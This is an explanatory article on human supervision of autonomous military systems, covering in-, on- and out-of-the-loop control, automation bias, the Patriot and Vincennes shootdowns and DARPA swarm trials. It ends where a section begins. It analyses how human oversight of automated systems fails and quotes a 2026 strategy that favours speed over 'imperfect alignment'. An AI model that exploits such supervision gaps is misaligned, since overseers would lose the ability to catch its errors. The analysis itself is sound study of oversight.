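# Human supervision of autonomous military systems: reduced cognitive load, other claimed benefits, and oversight problems

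## What autonomy is said to offer soldiers, and what supervising it requires

Human supervision of autonomous military systems means watching, approving or stopping the actions of machines that carry out part of a military task by themselves. Some of these machines are weapons, such as missile defences that can pick a target and fire at it without further orders. Others are software that proposes plans or targets for an officer to accept or reject. Armed forces have used automatic functions in weapons for decades, and the usual safeguard is a person who can withhold approval or stop the machine before it acts.

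Officials who want more autonomy tend to argue that it speeds up operations, reduces soldiers' mental workload, and keeps them farther from danger. Each of these effects can also weaken human supervision. Faster operations leave less time for checks, a supervisor with little to do may stop paying attention, and one far from the fighting sees only what the sensors send back.

### The three claims

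Autonomy is said to increase tempo, the speed at which a force moves from detecting something to deciding and acting on it. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from the office of U.S. Air Force chief scientist Mica Endsley, said autonomy would "reduce the time required to conduct time-critical operations". The clearest case was cyber defence, which requires responses within milliseconds, faster than any human can react. The office also expected longer range, more reliable operations and smaller crews, and it wanted uncrewed aircraft to go where people would be at high risk. The office advises the Air Force but does not set policy, so these were recommendations, not doctrine.

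The other two claims appear most plainly in the U.S. Army's *RAS Strategy* (2016), a draft plan for robotic and autonomous systems. One of its five objectives was to "lighten the Soldiers' physical and cognitive workloads". Cognitive load, or workload, is the mental effort that a task demands. The Army reasoned that leaders receive more information than they can use, and that software could collect, organise and rank it for them. Robots would relieve soldiers of keeping watch on long surveillance missions, and shared control software would let one soldier run several robots. Another objective was to protect the force by increasing standoff, the distance between a soldier and the danger in which the machine operates. The Army wanted "greater standoff distance from enemy formations and rockets, artillery, and mortars", and fewer soldiers in supply convoys. The final strategy of March 2017 kept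 both objectives, as the Army's slides show (Dvorak, 2017, *Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy*).

The draft also contains two versions of the tempo claim, which are in tension. In one, which the Army took from the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, autonomy increases "decision speed". In the other, it gives leaders "time and space to make decisions". A commander who saves ten minutes can use them to think longer or to act ten minutes sooner, but not both.

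The workload claim is similarly imprecise. If one soldier now runs four robots, the effort per robot may have fallen a lot while the soldier's total effort has stayed the same. Manufacturers make the strong version of the claim. *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* (Visser, 2026) cites Lockheed Martin for the view that teaming crewed with uncrewed aircraft reduces cognitive load and frees people for harder planning. A more careful and much more modest claim appears in *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (Tharrett, Pittaluga et al., 2020), a student report from the Naval Postgraduate School, which describes a kit meant to let special operations troops work with autonomous systems without increasing their load.

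By January 2026, speed had displaced the other claimed benefits. In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". The strategy sets up seven projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he wanted "blockers" removed in areas including testing and certification. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the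 risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

Much of this concerns the speed of buying and fielding software rather than the speed of combat, although Hegseth also ordered measurements of "operational cycle-time". The public memorandum does not mention soldiers' mental load, their distance from danger, or who will supervise the agents. A separate directive from the Department of Defense (the same department under its older name) still requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

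### In, on and out of the loop

The standard terms describe a person's role in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a short briefing for the US Congress, gives the American usage. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can engage by itself while operators monitor it and can halt it. With a human *out* of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets after activation without human intervention.

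Having a human in the loop is easy to confuse with having a human on the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, usefully separate the two by asking, in effect, what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, there is no output without the human's contribution. With a human on the loop, the process runs by default, and the human can only prevent or change the result. Older scales of automation treat these as neighbouring levels: at level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the step between those levels changes the kind of role the person has. If the supervisor is distracted or overwhelmed, a level 5 system doesn't fire, while a level 6 system goes ahead with every shot.

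Putting a human in the loop or on the loop doesn't guarantee a real check. Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as in the loop however routine it has become, so a person who approves everything still qualifies. They contrast this with a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for the driver to correct, so the driver can at most adjust the settings beforehand. Similarly, an operator is only nominally on the loop if the weapon finishes its engagement before they can react.

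An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon's definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes, includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The term therefore covers weapons with a human "on the loop" as well as those with a human "out of the loop", though many people use it only for the latter. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recently complained that the term has no settled meaning. The broad definition is better for thinking about supervision because it includes the weapons that someone is supposed to be watching. A common example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area until it finds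 something to attack). Its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous, and according to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts accept that it qualifies as an autonomous weapon system.

A decision-support system, by contrast, recommends targets or plans, and a person accepts or rejects them. Visser's example is the target-recommendation software used in Israel, which shortens the process from surveillance to strike but leaves the decision to a human. The newest AI seems to be entering military use as decision support. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 paper *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* found no public evidence of any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general models) in an American autonomous weapon.

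Decision support raises a supervision problem even though a human is always in the loop. Baum and Laux's second question is whether the person forms a judgment independently of the machine or through it. When an officer approves a target after reading only the software's own summary of the evidence, nothing can happen without the officer's approval, but the officer's judgment is based on the output it is supposed to check.

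### How to measure mental load

Researchers measure cognitive load in three main ways. The simplest is to ask. The most widely used questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task the operator rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the operator thinks the task went (on this last scale a poor performance gets the high number). The operator then goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks, for each pair, the one that contributed more to the load. The number of times a scale wins is its weight, and the overall score is

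score = (sum of weight × rating over the six scales) ÷ 15.

If mental demand is rated 80 and is chosen in all five of its pairs, it adds 80 × 5 ÷ 15, or about 27 points, to the total. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the six ratings.

The second method gives the operator a small extra task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task leaves little spare capacity. The third measures heart rate, pupil size or the brain's electrical activity. Tharrett and colleagues recommended the second and third kinds of evidence for training. Instructors would use performance and neuro-physiological data to find the situations that overload a particular operator and adjust the training to that person.

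None of these instruments measures supervision. A low NASA-TLX score shows that the work felt easy, which may be because the software took over tedious tasks and left the operator free to think, or because the operator had stopped following events. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to plant an error and see whether the operator catches it.

### What automation does to the person watching it

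Endsley's office at the U.S. Air Force did not expect autonomy to reduce mental workload by itself. In *Autonomous Horizons*, it drew on about four decades of research and experience with automation to warn that automation tends to lower people's awareness, that its complexity can increase their mental workload, and that decision aids often slow decisions without the hoped-for gain in accuracy. These effects are nearly the reverse of the benefits described on the report's first page.

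The central concept in these warnings is situation awareness, on which Endsley had done much of the founding research. It has three levels. The first is having the data, for instance that an aircraft is on the screen. The second is understanding what the data mean for the task, for instance that the aircraft is an airliner. The third is projecting what will happen next. A display can present the data very well without helping the operator understand them or project what will happen next.

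People who watch automation instead of doing the task lose some of this awareness and, over time, some of their skill. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. The term is confusing because the person affected usually has a formal place in or on the loop. Endsley's office wrote that the supervisor is slow to notice that something has gone wrong, and then slow to work out what it is. The office gave three causes. Interfaces often give little feedback about the state of the system. People are bad at monitoring, and their attention slips after as little as 30 minutes. Watching is also passive, so the watcher takes in less than someone doing the work.

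In aviation, automation generally reduced pilots' workload en route, when they had little to do, and increased it around take-off and landing, when they were busiest. An average over the whole flight would hide this difference. Automation also replaced visible manual tasks with the less visible task of figuring out what the automation was doing. Even highly trained pilots did not fully understand all the modes of their flight computers.

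*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why this happens. In her account, designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can, which leaves operators with the hard cases that designers could not work out how to automate. In particular, operators must monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and the automation has removed the practice. It also requires a sense of what has been going on, which takes time to build up, and a failure seldom allows that time. Monitoring is difficult too, because operators have to judge whether the machine is deciding correctly, even though it was installed because it decides better or faster than they do. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators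 get the least experience of failure.

Her argument, which came from industrial process control, undercuts the idea that a human will always be ready and fully able to take over when the machine breaks down. It doesn't show that automation makes things worse overall, because a plant with fewer failures may still be safer even if its operators handle each failure less well.

A supervisor who is awake and informed can still trust the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which the person follows the machine's wrong advice, sometimes despite contrary evidence in plain view. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that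 people are tempted to hand over their judgment to the same systems that reduce their cognitive load, which is the benefit armed forces want.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after finding that people abandoned a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it beat a human. Kahn gives a military example in which distrust would be dangerous. During a catapult launch from a carrier, a US Navy F/A-18's flight computer sets the aircraft's angle, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual therefore tells pilots to "remain out of the loop" but to "closely monitor the catapult sequence".

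### Four conditions of effective supervision

Effective supervision requires someone who can notice an error and stop it before it does harm. That person needs time, information, attention and authority. The list condenses several recent accounts. Baum and Laux hold that the human needs the right position in the causal chain and the capacities, information and authority to use it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) require that the overseer understand when action is necessary and have the control to take it, and they make the organisation responsible for providing enough time and resources. Both papers are conceptual, and neither measures how often real supervisors meet these conditions.

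The conditions can fail separately, and strength in one does little to make up for the lack of another. A veto window of a few seconds is useless to someone who needs a minute to understand the display. Information is inadequate if everything the supervisor sees has already passed through the system under supervision. An operator with enough time and data may still not be looking at the display in the fourth hour of a quiet shift. Authority requires both a working control and a rule that permits its use.

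Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, not by whether an overseer is present. They describe three increasingly ambitious levels of oversight. In a handover, the human takes control when the machine fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the human finds particular bad outputs and overrides them. In synergy, the human steps in only when the machine is wrong, and the pair does better than either alone. They also warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it creates an illusion of control. Kahn similarly objects that simply adding a human check can increase the load on someone already under stress, and so cancel the benefit that justified the automation.

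### Counting the errors that get through

A simple count shows how a more accurate machine can still let more errors through:

uncaught errors = decisions × machine error rate × share of errors the supervisor misses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine makes 100 decisions in a slow operation and gets 10% of them wrong. If the supervisor misses 20% of those errors, two get through. A faster, more accurate machine makes 1,000 decisions in the same period and gets only 3% wrong, but the supervisor has less time for each decision and misses half the errors, so 15 get through. The third row of the table shows the result if the supervisor still missed only 20%.

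| Operation | Decisions | Machine error rate | Share missed | Uncaught errors | Uncaught per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 10% | 20% | 2 | 2.0 |
| Fast, with a hurried supervisor | 1,000 | 3% | 50% | 15 | 1.5 |
| Fast, with an equally sharp supervisor | 1,000 | 3% | 20% | 6 | 0.6 |

Between the first row and the second, the rate per decision falls from 2% to 1.5% while the total rises more than sevenfold. Both comparisons are accurate, and which one matters more depends on what sets the number of decisions. If the enemy sets it by launching missiles, the defender has to face them all anyway, so the rate is the better guide. If the number grows because the machine is fast, as it may when software proposes targets, the total matters more. To hold the total at two, the supervisor of the fast operation would have to miss fewer than 7% of the errors, about a third of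 the share missed by the supervisor of the slow one, with less time for each decision.

The formula also makes the three factors look independent, but they probably aren't. As a machine improves, its errors become rarer, and people are worse at spotting rare events. The remaining errors may also be the subtle ones, so supervisors can miss a larger share of them even when they aren't rushed.

A supervisor can also make the opposite mistake and override a correct decision. In the fast operation, the machine makes 970 correct decisions. If the supervisor wrongly overrides 2% of them, that adds about 19 errors, more than the 15 machine errors the same supervisor catches. If all errors were equally serious, this operation would do better with no supervisor whenever the wrongful override rate exceeded about 1.5%. But some errors are more serious than others. A ship's crew that wrongly stops an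 interceptor may lose the ship, while an officer who wrongly removes a target from a list can usually put it back the next day.

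## Patriot and Aegis: supervising automatic air defence

Air defence raised the problem of supervision early because people often cannot do the job by hand. A crew may have to track many aircraft and missiles at once, tell friends from enemies, and fire before an incoming weapon arrives. In the American systems Patriot and Aegis, computers do much of this work. Patriot, which the Army first fielded in 1984, is a land-based system of radar, control station and missile launchers. Aegis is the Navy's shipboard counterpart. Investigators have examined three mistaken shootdowns by these systems in unusual detail. The Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

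The case for automation is strongest against ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that engaging them is too complex and too brief for a person to take part directly. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot and other air defence systems for more than 35 years. A contractor's engineer told him that Patriot's automatic mode used logic adapted from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Unlike Safeguard, Patriot operates where friendly aircraft fly, and the chance of misidentifying something there is much higher.

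### A Patriot engagement, step by step

An engagement starts when the radar detects an object. The computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, from its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal from the battery. A friendly aircraft's equipment should automatically send back the right reply, but a missing reply doesn't prove that the aircraft is hostile, since the equipment may be broken. The operators see the classification as a symbol on a screen.

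The crew is then supposed to consider information the radar can't supply, such as reports from headquarters about friendly aircraft nearby, and to apply the rules of engagement, which define when the crew may fire.

In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. One switch therefore moves the crew from "in the loop" to "on the loop". In both modes, an operator can abort the missile in flight. The launchers also have their own setting, and a launcher on standby won't fire even if the battery is in automatic mode.

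The time a crew has to veto varies, running from when the symbol appears to the last useful moment to fire. In the Tornado case, it was about a minute. Ballistic missiles usually leave less time, and Hawley thinks their timelines are often too short for a crew even to get permission from an Air Force controller.

Hawley's main complaint about the design is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing. It has few "decision leverage points", his term for places where an operator can influence the engagement without taking it over completely.

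### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, Tornado ZG710 was descending over Kuwait towards its base at Ali Al Salem. A US Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, hitting the Tornado and killing both men aboard. The British defence minister responsible told Parliament that the battery had made the mistake while following its rules of engagement (Caplin, 2004).

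The RAF's Board of Inquiry traced the error to several failures (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). The first was that the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide. A Tornado beginning its descent met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

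Identification failed in both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the crew had no cockpit warning of it. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. A correct reply in the encrypted mode, Mode 4, would have prevented the engagement. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Board believed that poor communications might explain this, since the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States and it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

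The Board lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the machine acted by itself. Because of this isolation, the crew could not see the wider air picture. With it, they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The finding on training is the most relevant to supervision. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but had practised recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The Board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed them.

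The Board did not specify in its published summary which mode the battery was using. It described a crew that had a minute to decide and then launched, while Hawley blames both 2003 losses on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. On either account, people at the screen had the power to prevent the shot.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

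On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed the F/A-18C of Lieutenant Nathan White as he returned to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, as The Register (2004) reported. Hawley describes how the new safeguard failed. Electromagnetic interference had produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who only wanted to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so his order was in effect an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure.

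The interceptor then flew towards a missile that did not exist. In Hawley's account it was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by collision. The seeker found White's aircraft. If Hawley is right, nobody on the ground was looking at a misidentified fighter, although the incident is usually summarised as Patriot mistaking an F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit a fighter.

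An Army board found that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and recommended reprimanding him for not doing so. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight bias, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board counted eight definite successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

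The Board also found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. First, the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that no one had put enough effort into fixing it. Second, air defence systems did not share and match their radar tracks, though people tended to assume they did, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties and the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile.

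This ratio makes even a very accurate classifier dangerous. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, 41,000 flights give at most about 2.5 million pairings of a flight with a battery. If every pairing counted as an encounter, two shootdowns would be an error rate of less than one per million. Most flights came nowhere near most batteries, but even with a hundred times fewer encounters, the error rate would be only about 1 in 12,500. Yet two of the 11 engagements Hawley counts, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. An operator who saw a symbol for an incoming missile needed to know how often that symbol was right, which the system's excellent record across all flights did not show.

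The Defense Science Board wanted "more operator involvement and control", supported by changes to software, displays and training. It also asked for repairs to IFF, better links between air defence systems, and protective measures such as safe return corridors for aircraft. Some of these would reduce the number of errors that reach the operator, which seems at least as valuable as asking the operator to catch more of them. People also mistake friendly forces for enemies without Patriot's software. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

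### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley had expected something like the two losses for more than a decade. Studies he worked on before Patriot entered service supported the view that its automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The algorithms were "brittle", meaning they couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army was very pleased with Patriot's performance. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none was shot down. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper that applied existing research on automation to air defence. He also urged caution in conversations with the people who developed the system and its training, but "got nowhere". The Army later used less experienced crews and gave them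 less training.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then in charge of the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to examine the incidents. According to *Not by widgets alone*, in the Armed Forces Journal, he was worried by "unwarranted trust in automation" and by crews who seemed not to take in what was on their screens. He also asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment after nearly 24 hours of boredom.

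According to Hawley, the laboratory concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, failed to prepare crews to oversee automatic operations, and treated supervising a nearly autonomous weapon as a version of operating one by hand. Training consisted largely of "rote drills" that qualified soldiers for crew duty without teaching them to judge unusual cases. Hawley argues that such training makes people brittle in the same way as the algorithms, so the two tend to fail together in situations that neither the programmers nor the instructors foresaw. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

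He proposes three remedies:

- Crews and commanders should accept that the system makes mistakes, and learn from experience which situations call for extra scrutiny.
- Training should be longer and hands-on, with hard cases that stretch a crew's understanding. Soldiers should also stay in the job long enough to become expert.
- Developers should test how people and the machine work together while there is still time to change the design. The Pentagon's usual practice leaves most of this testing until development is nearly complete.

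The Army adopted some of this. It added oversight of engagement decisions, accepted that the system is not always right, and taught trainees how to question a classification. But as of 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and it still moved soldiers out of these jobs too soon. Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not go as planned.

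His remedies are in some tension with his diagnosis. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects, and admits he is no longer sure what adequate training for it would be. If he is right, better training may reduce the errors without making the crew a dependable check on the system.

*Patriot Wars* is also, in his words, "mostly a personal story", by someone with good reason to think events proved him right. Two incidents are too few to show how often his warnings would hold, and he says people in his field can predict the kinds of errors much better than their number or timing. But the RAF's Board, which had no stake in his argument, and the Defense Science Board both reached similar conclusions about trust and training.

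### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield in Iran. Seven minutes later the ship shot down the plane with two missiles, killing about 290 people.

The following account comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship's computers, producing an almost second-by-second record of what data the system had and what the crew believed.

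The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked USS Stark the year before, and the Navy had then stressed that commanders did not have to wait for someone to shoot first. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the July 4th weekend. Of the 150 contacts that US ships in the area had challenged by radio in the previous month, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. The airliner was 27 minutes behind schedule, so the timetable the crew consulted was of little help.

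Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, was busy with the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats, and the turn threw books and equipment off the desks in the control room. Rogers first heard of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired. The aircraft did not answer repeated warnings on the military and civilian emergency frequencies.

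At about 0651 Greenwich time, the ship's crew told their superiors that they intended to engage at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The superiors agreed but wanted the aircraft warned first. At 20 miles Rogers held fire, partly because the aircraft was not giving off the radar signals he expected from a fighter. Then a petty officer began to report over the internal circuit that the aircraft was losing altitude. Rogers turned his firing key at 0654 and 5 seconds, and the first missile struck 38 seconds later.

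In fact the Airbus was climbing normally in a civilian air corridor. The table compares the computer data at the moment of launch with what the Vincennes reported afterwards.

| | System data | Report from the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
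| Type of aircraft | not determined | F-14 |

The public heard the crew's version first. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the aircraft was diving, flying at over 500 miles an hour and outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Did Aegis identify the airliner correctly?

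Aegis correctly measured the aircraft's position, course, speed and altitude and correctly recorded its IFF code, but people had to decide what type of aircraft it was. Crowe, in his endorsement of Fogarty's findings, wrote that nobody had ever promoted Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. The radar operators could not even judge the size of a contact. Some recent papers say that Aegis identified the type of aircraft and that the crew overrode it, which goes further than the investigation's findings.

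The code was also inconclusive. The airliner normally replied in Mode III, but Iranian military aircraft had used all three modes and sometimes followed civilian routes. Crowe thought the sensors gave "no clear piece of information that it was not an F-14".

One of the ship's instruments also gave a misleading reading. Early in the flight, an operator's IFF indicator showed a Mode II reply with code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had aimed the query at the area around Bandar Abbas, and the aim did not automatically follow the aircraft as it flew away. In the atmospheric conditions that day, the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The indicator was separate from the main track file, which only ever held the Mode III code. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague then labelled the track "F-14" on the large display that Rogers and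 his senior officers used.

Individual consoles showed the correct altitude in numbers, but the large screen could not show altitude in real time, and it carried a wrong label that a person had entered. An officer watching the large screen would have seen an approaching aircraft labelled as a fighter, with nothing to indicate that it was climbing.

The altitude error is harder to explain, because the petty officer who reported that the aircraft was descending had a console that showed it climbing. General George Crist of U.S. Central Command, in another endorsement printed by the US Department of Defense, attributed the error to stress combined with what the Navy's medical team called "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced that an attack is under way may reject data that don't fit. Rogers's air-warfare adviser, who had "no reason to doubt" his shipmates, accepted the report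 and passed it on, although a glance at the console in front of him would have shown that it was wrong. Another officer saw the aircraft climbing, jumped up and said that it might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged him by raising a hand.

Aboard USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, the captain saw an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. Two of his sailors recalled identifying it as a civilian flight. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

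The senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely that this report alone was decisive, given the short time and the many other signs of danger. Crist thought it may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the data from his combat system, he "might not have engaged". Fogarty's judgement seems about right. The data would have removed two of the strongest reasons for firing, the F-14 identification and the dive, but would not have shown Rogers that the aircraft was an airliner.

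All three nevertheless held that Rogers had acted properly given what he knew. Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether a contact was ascending or descending, and he wanted some way to separate crucial information from the rest. Crist suggested that the Navy test how stress affects crews on such ships. He also ordered a correction to local guidance that initially labelled all tracks coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

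### Two roles for the human

In 2024, Lauren Kahn and co-authors at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared how doctrine, settings and training assign different roles to the human in Patriot and Aegis practice. The official inquiries and Hawley's account show how much those roles differed in these cases.

Under its doctrine, the Army expected Patriot's computer to classify the target and the crew to trust it, while the Navy left identification to its officers and the decision to fire to the captain. American policy has required "positive human control" of automated missile defences for decades, but Hawley complains that no one has clearly defined the term and that in practice it can mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The Vincennes had far more human control than that, since Rogers turned a key and a sailor asked for and received verbal confirmation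 of the order, then pressed a second control to authorise firing.

The two systems were also set differently. Patriot's automatic mode committed a battery to fire at any qualifying track as soon as a launcher was ready, whereas the long-range missiles on the Vincennes required human action to fire. Even the ship's working close-in gun, the last defence against an incoming missile, was under a "hold fire" order, though it was in automatic mode.

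The Vincennes crew's preparation was mixed, which complicates any simple contrast between a careless Army and a careful Navy. The ship held the highest readiness rating before it sailed. In May 1988 its crew had practised picking out attacking aircraft among ordinary air traffic near Clark Air Base in the Philippines, a task very similar to the one they failed in July. But they had missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because the ship deployed early. Rogers had also rearranged his air-warfare team, putting a less experienced officer in a key position. Crist thought this change removed a double check.

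### Would more human control have prevented these deaths?

The F/A-18 case is the best evidence that semi-automatic mode would have helped. In that mode, the order to ready the launchers would only have readied them, as the tactical director intended, and someone would have had to authorise the shot separately. That step might have saved White. But the person at the console would have seen a ballistic missile on the screen, had little time to decide, and been under instruction to trust the system. The standby rule was also meant to add human control, and it failed because the man using it had lost track of which mode the system was in.

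Adding another approval step would probably have done little to prevent the Tornado shootdown unless it had also slowed the launch. The Patriot crew already had the power to stop the launch, but they lacked the identification codes, the wider air picture, and any practice with false alarms.

The Vincennes case was the opposite, since people controlled every step and the computer's figures were better than theirs. Additional human approval didn't help, because the superiors who agreed to the engagement relied on the ship's own report and had no time to verify it. Baum and Laux ask whether a person judges independently of the machine or through it, and the same question applies to relying on other people. Several officers approved or advised the shot, but most of them depended on what the same few people told them.

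A human decision based on the machine's measurements would have helped on the Vincennes, which is close to Fogarty's point. Automatic firing would not have helped. The ship had announced that it would engage at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The aircraft did not turn, so a machine carrying out that intention would have fired more than a minute before Rogers did. Rogers used his discretion to wait, and if someone had read him the correct altitude during that time, he might have kept waiting.

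Tighter human control can also weaken defence against real attacks, which a count of friendly-fire deaths doesn't show. Despite his criticism, Hawley still wants a highly automated mode for attacks by large numbers of ballistic missiles, when operators who insist on handling each one could be overwhelmed. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for every engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Its crews did not fire again, and by luck they faced no more Iraqi ballistic missiles.

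## One operator and a hundred robots: the DARPA swarm exercises

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested whether one person could direct a hundred or more small robots through a town. Its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme ran six field exercises at mock towns where American troops train for urban combat. Two teams of contractors, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, built swarms of inexpensive drones and ground rovers. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that one user of the Northrop Grumman system controlled 174 vehicles at the last exercise, in November 2021. The paper describes the benefit as a soldier directing 150 or more platforms instead of one.

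The Raytheon team also measured the operator's workload. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Their data are probably the best public evidence that one person can run a large swarm without being overwhelmed for long, but handling the workload doesn't mean that person can also catch the swarm's errors.

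### Calling a play

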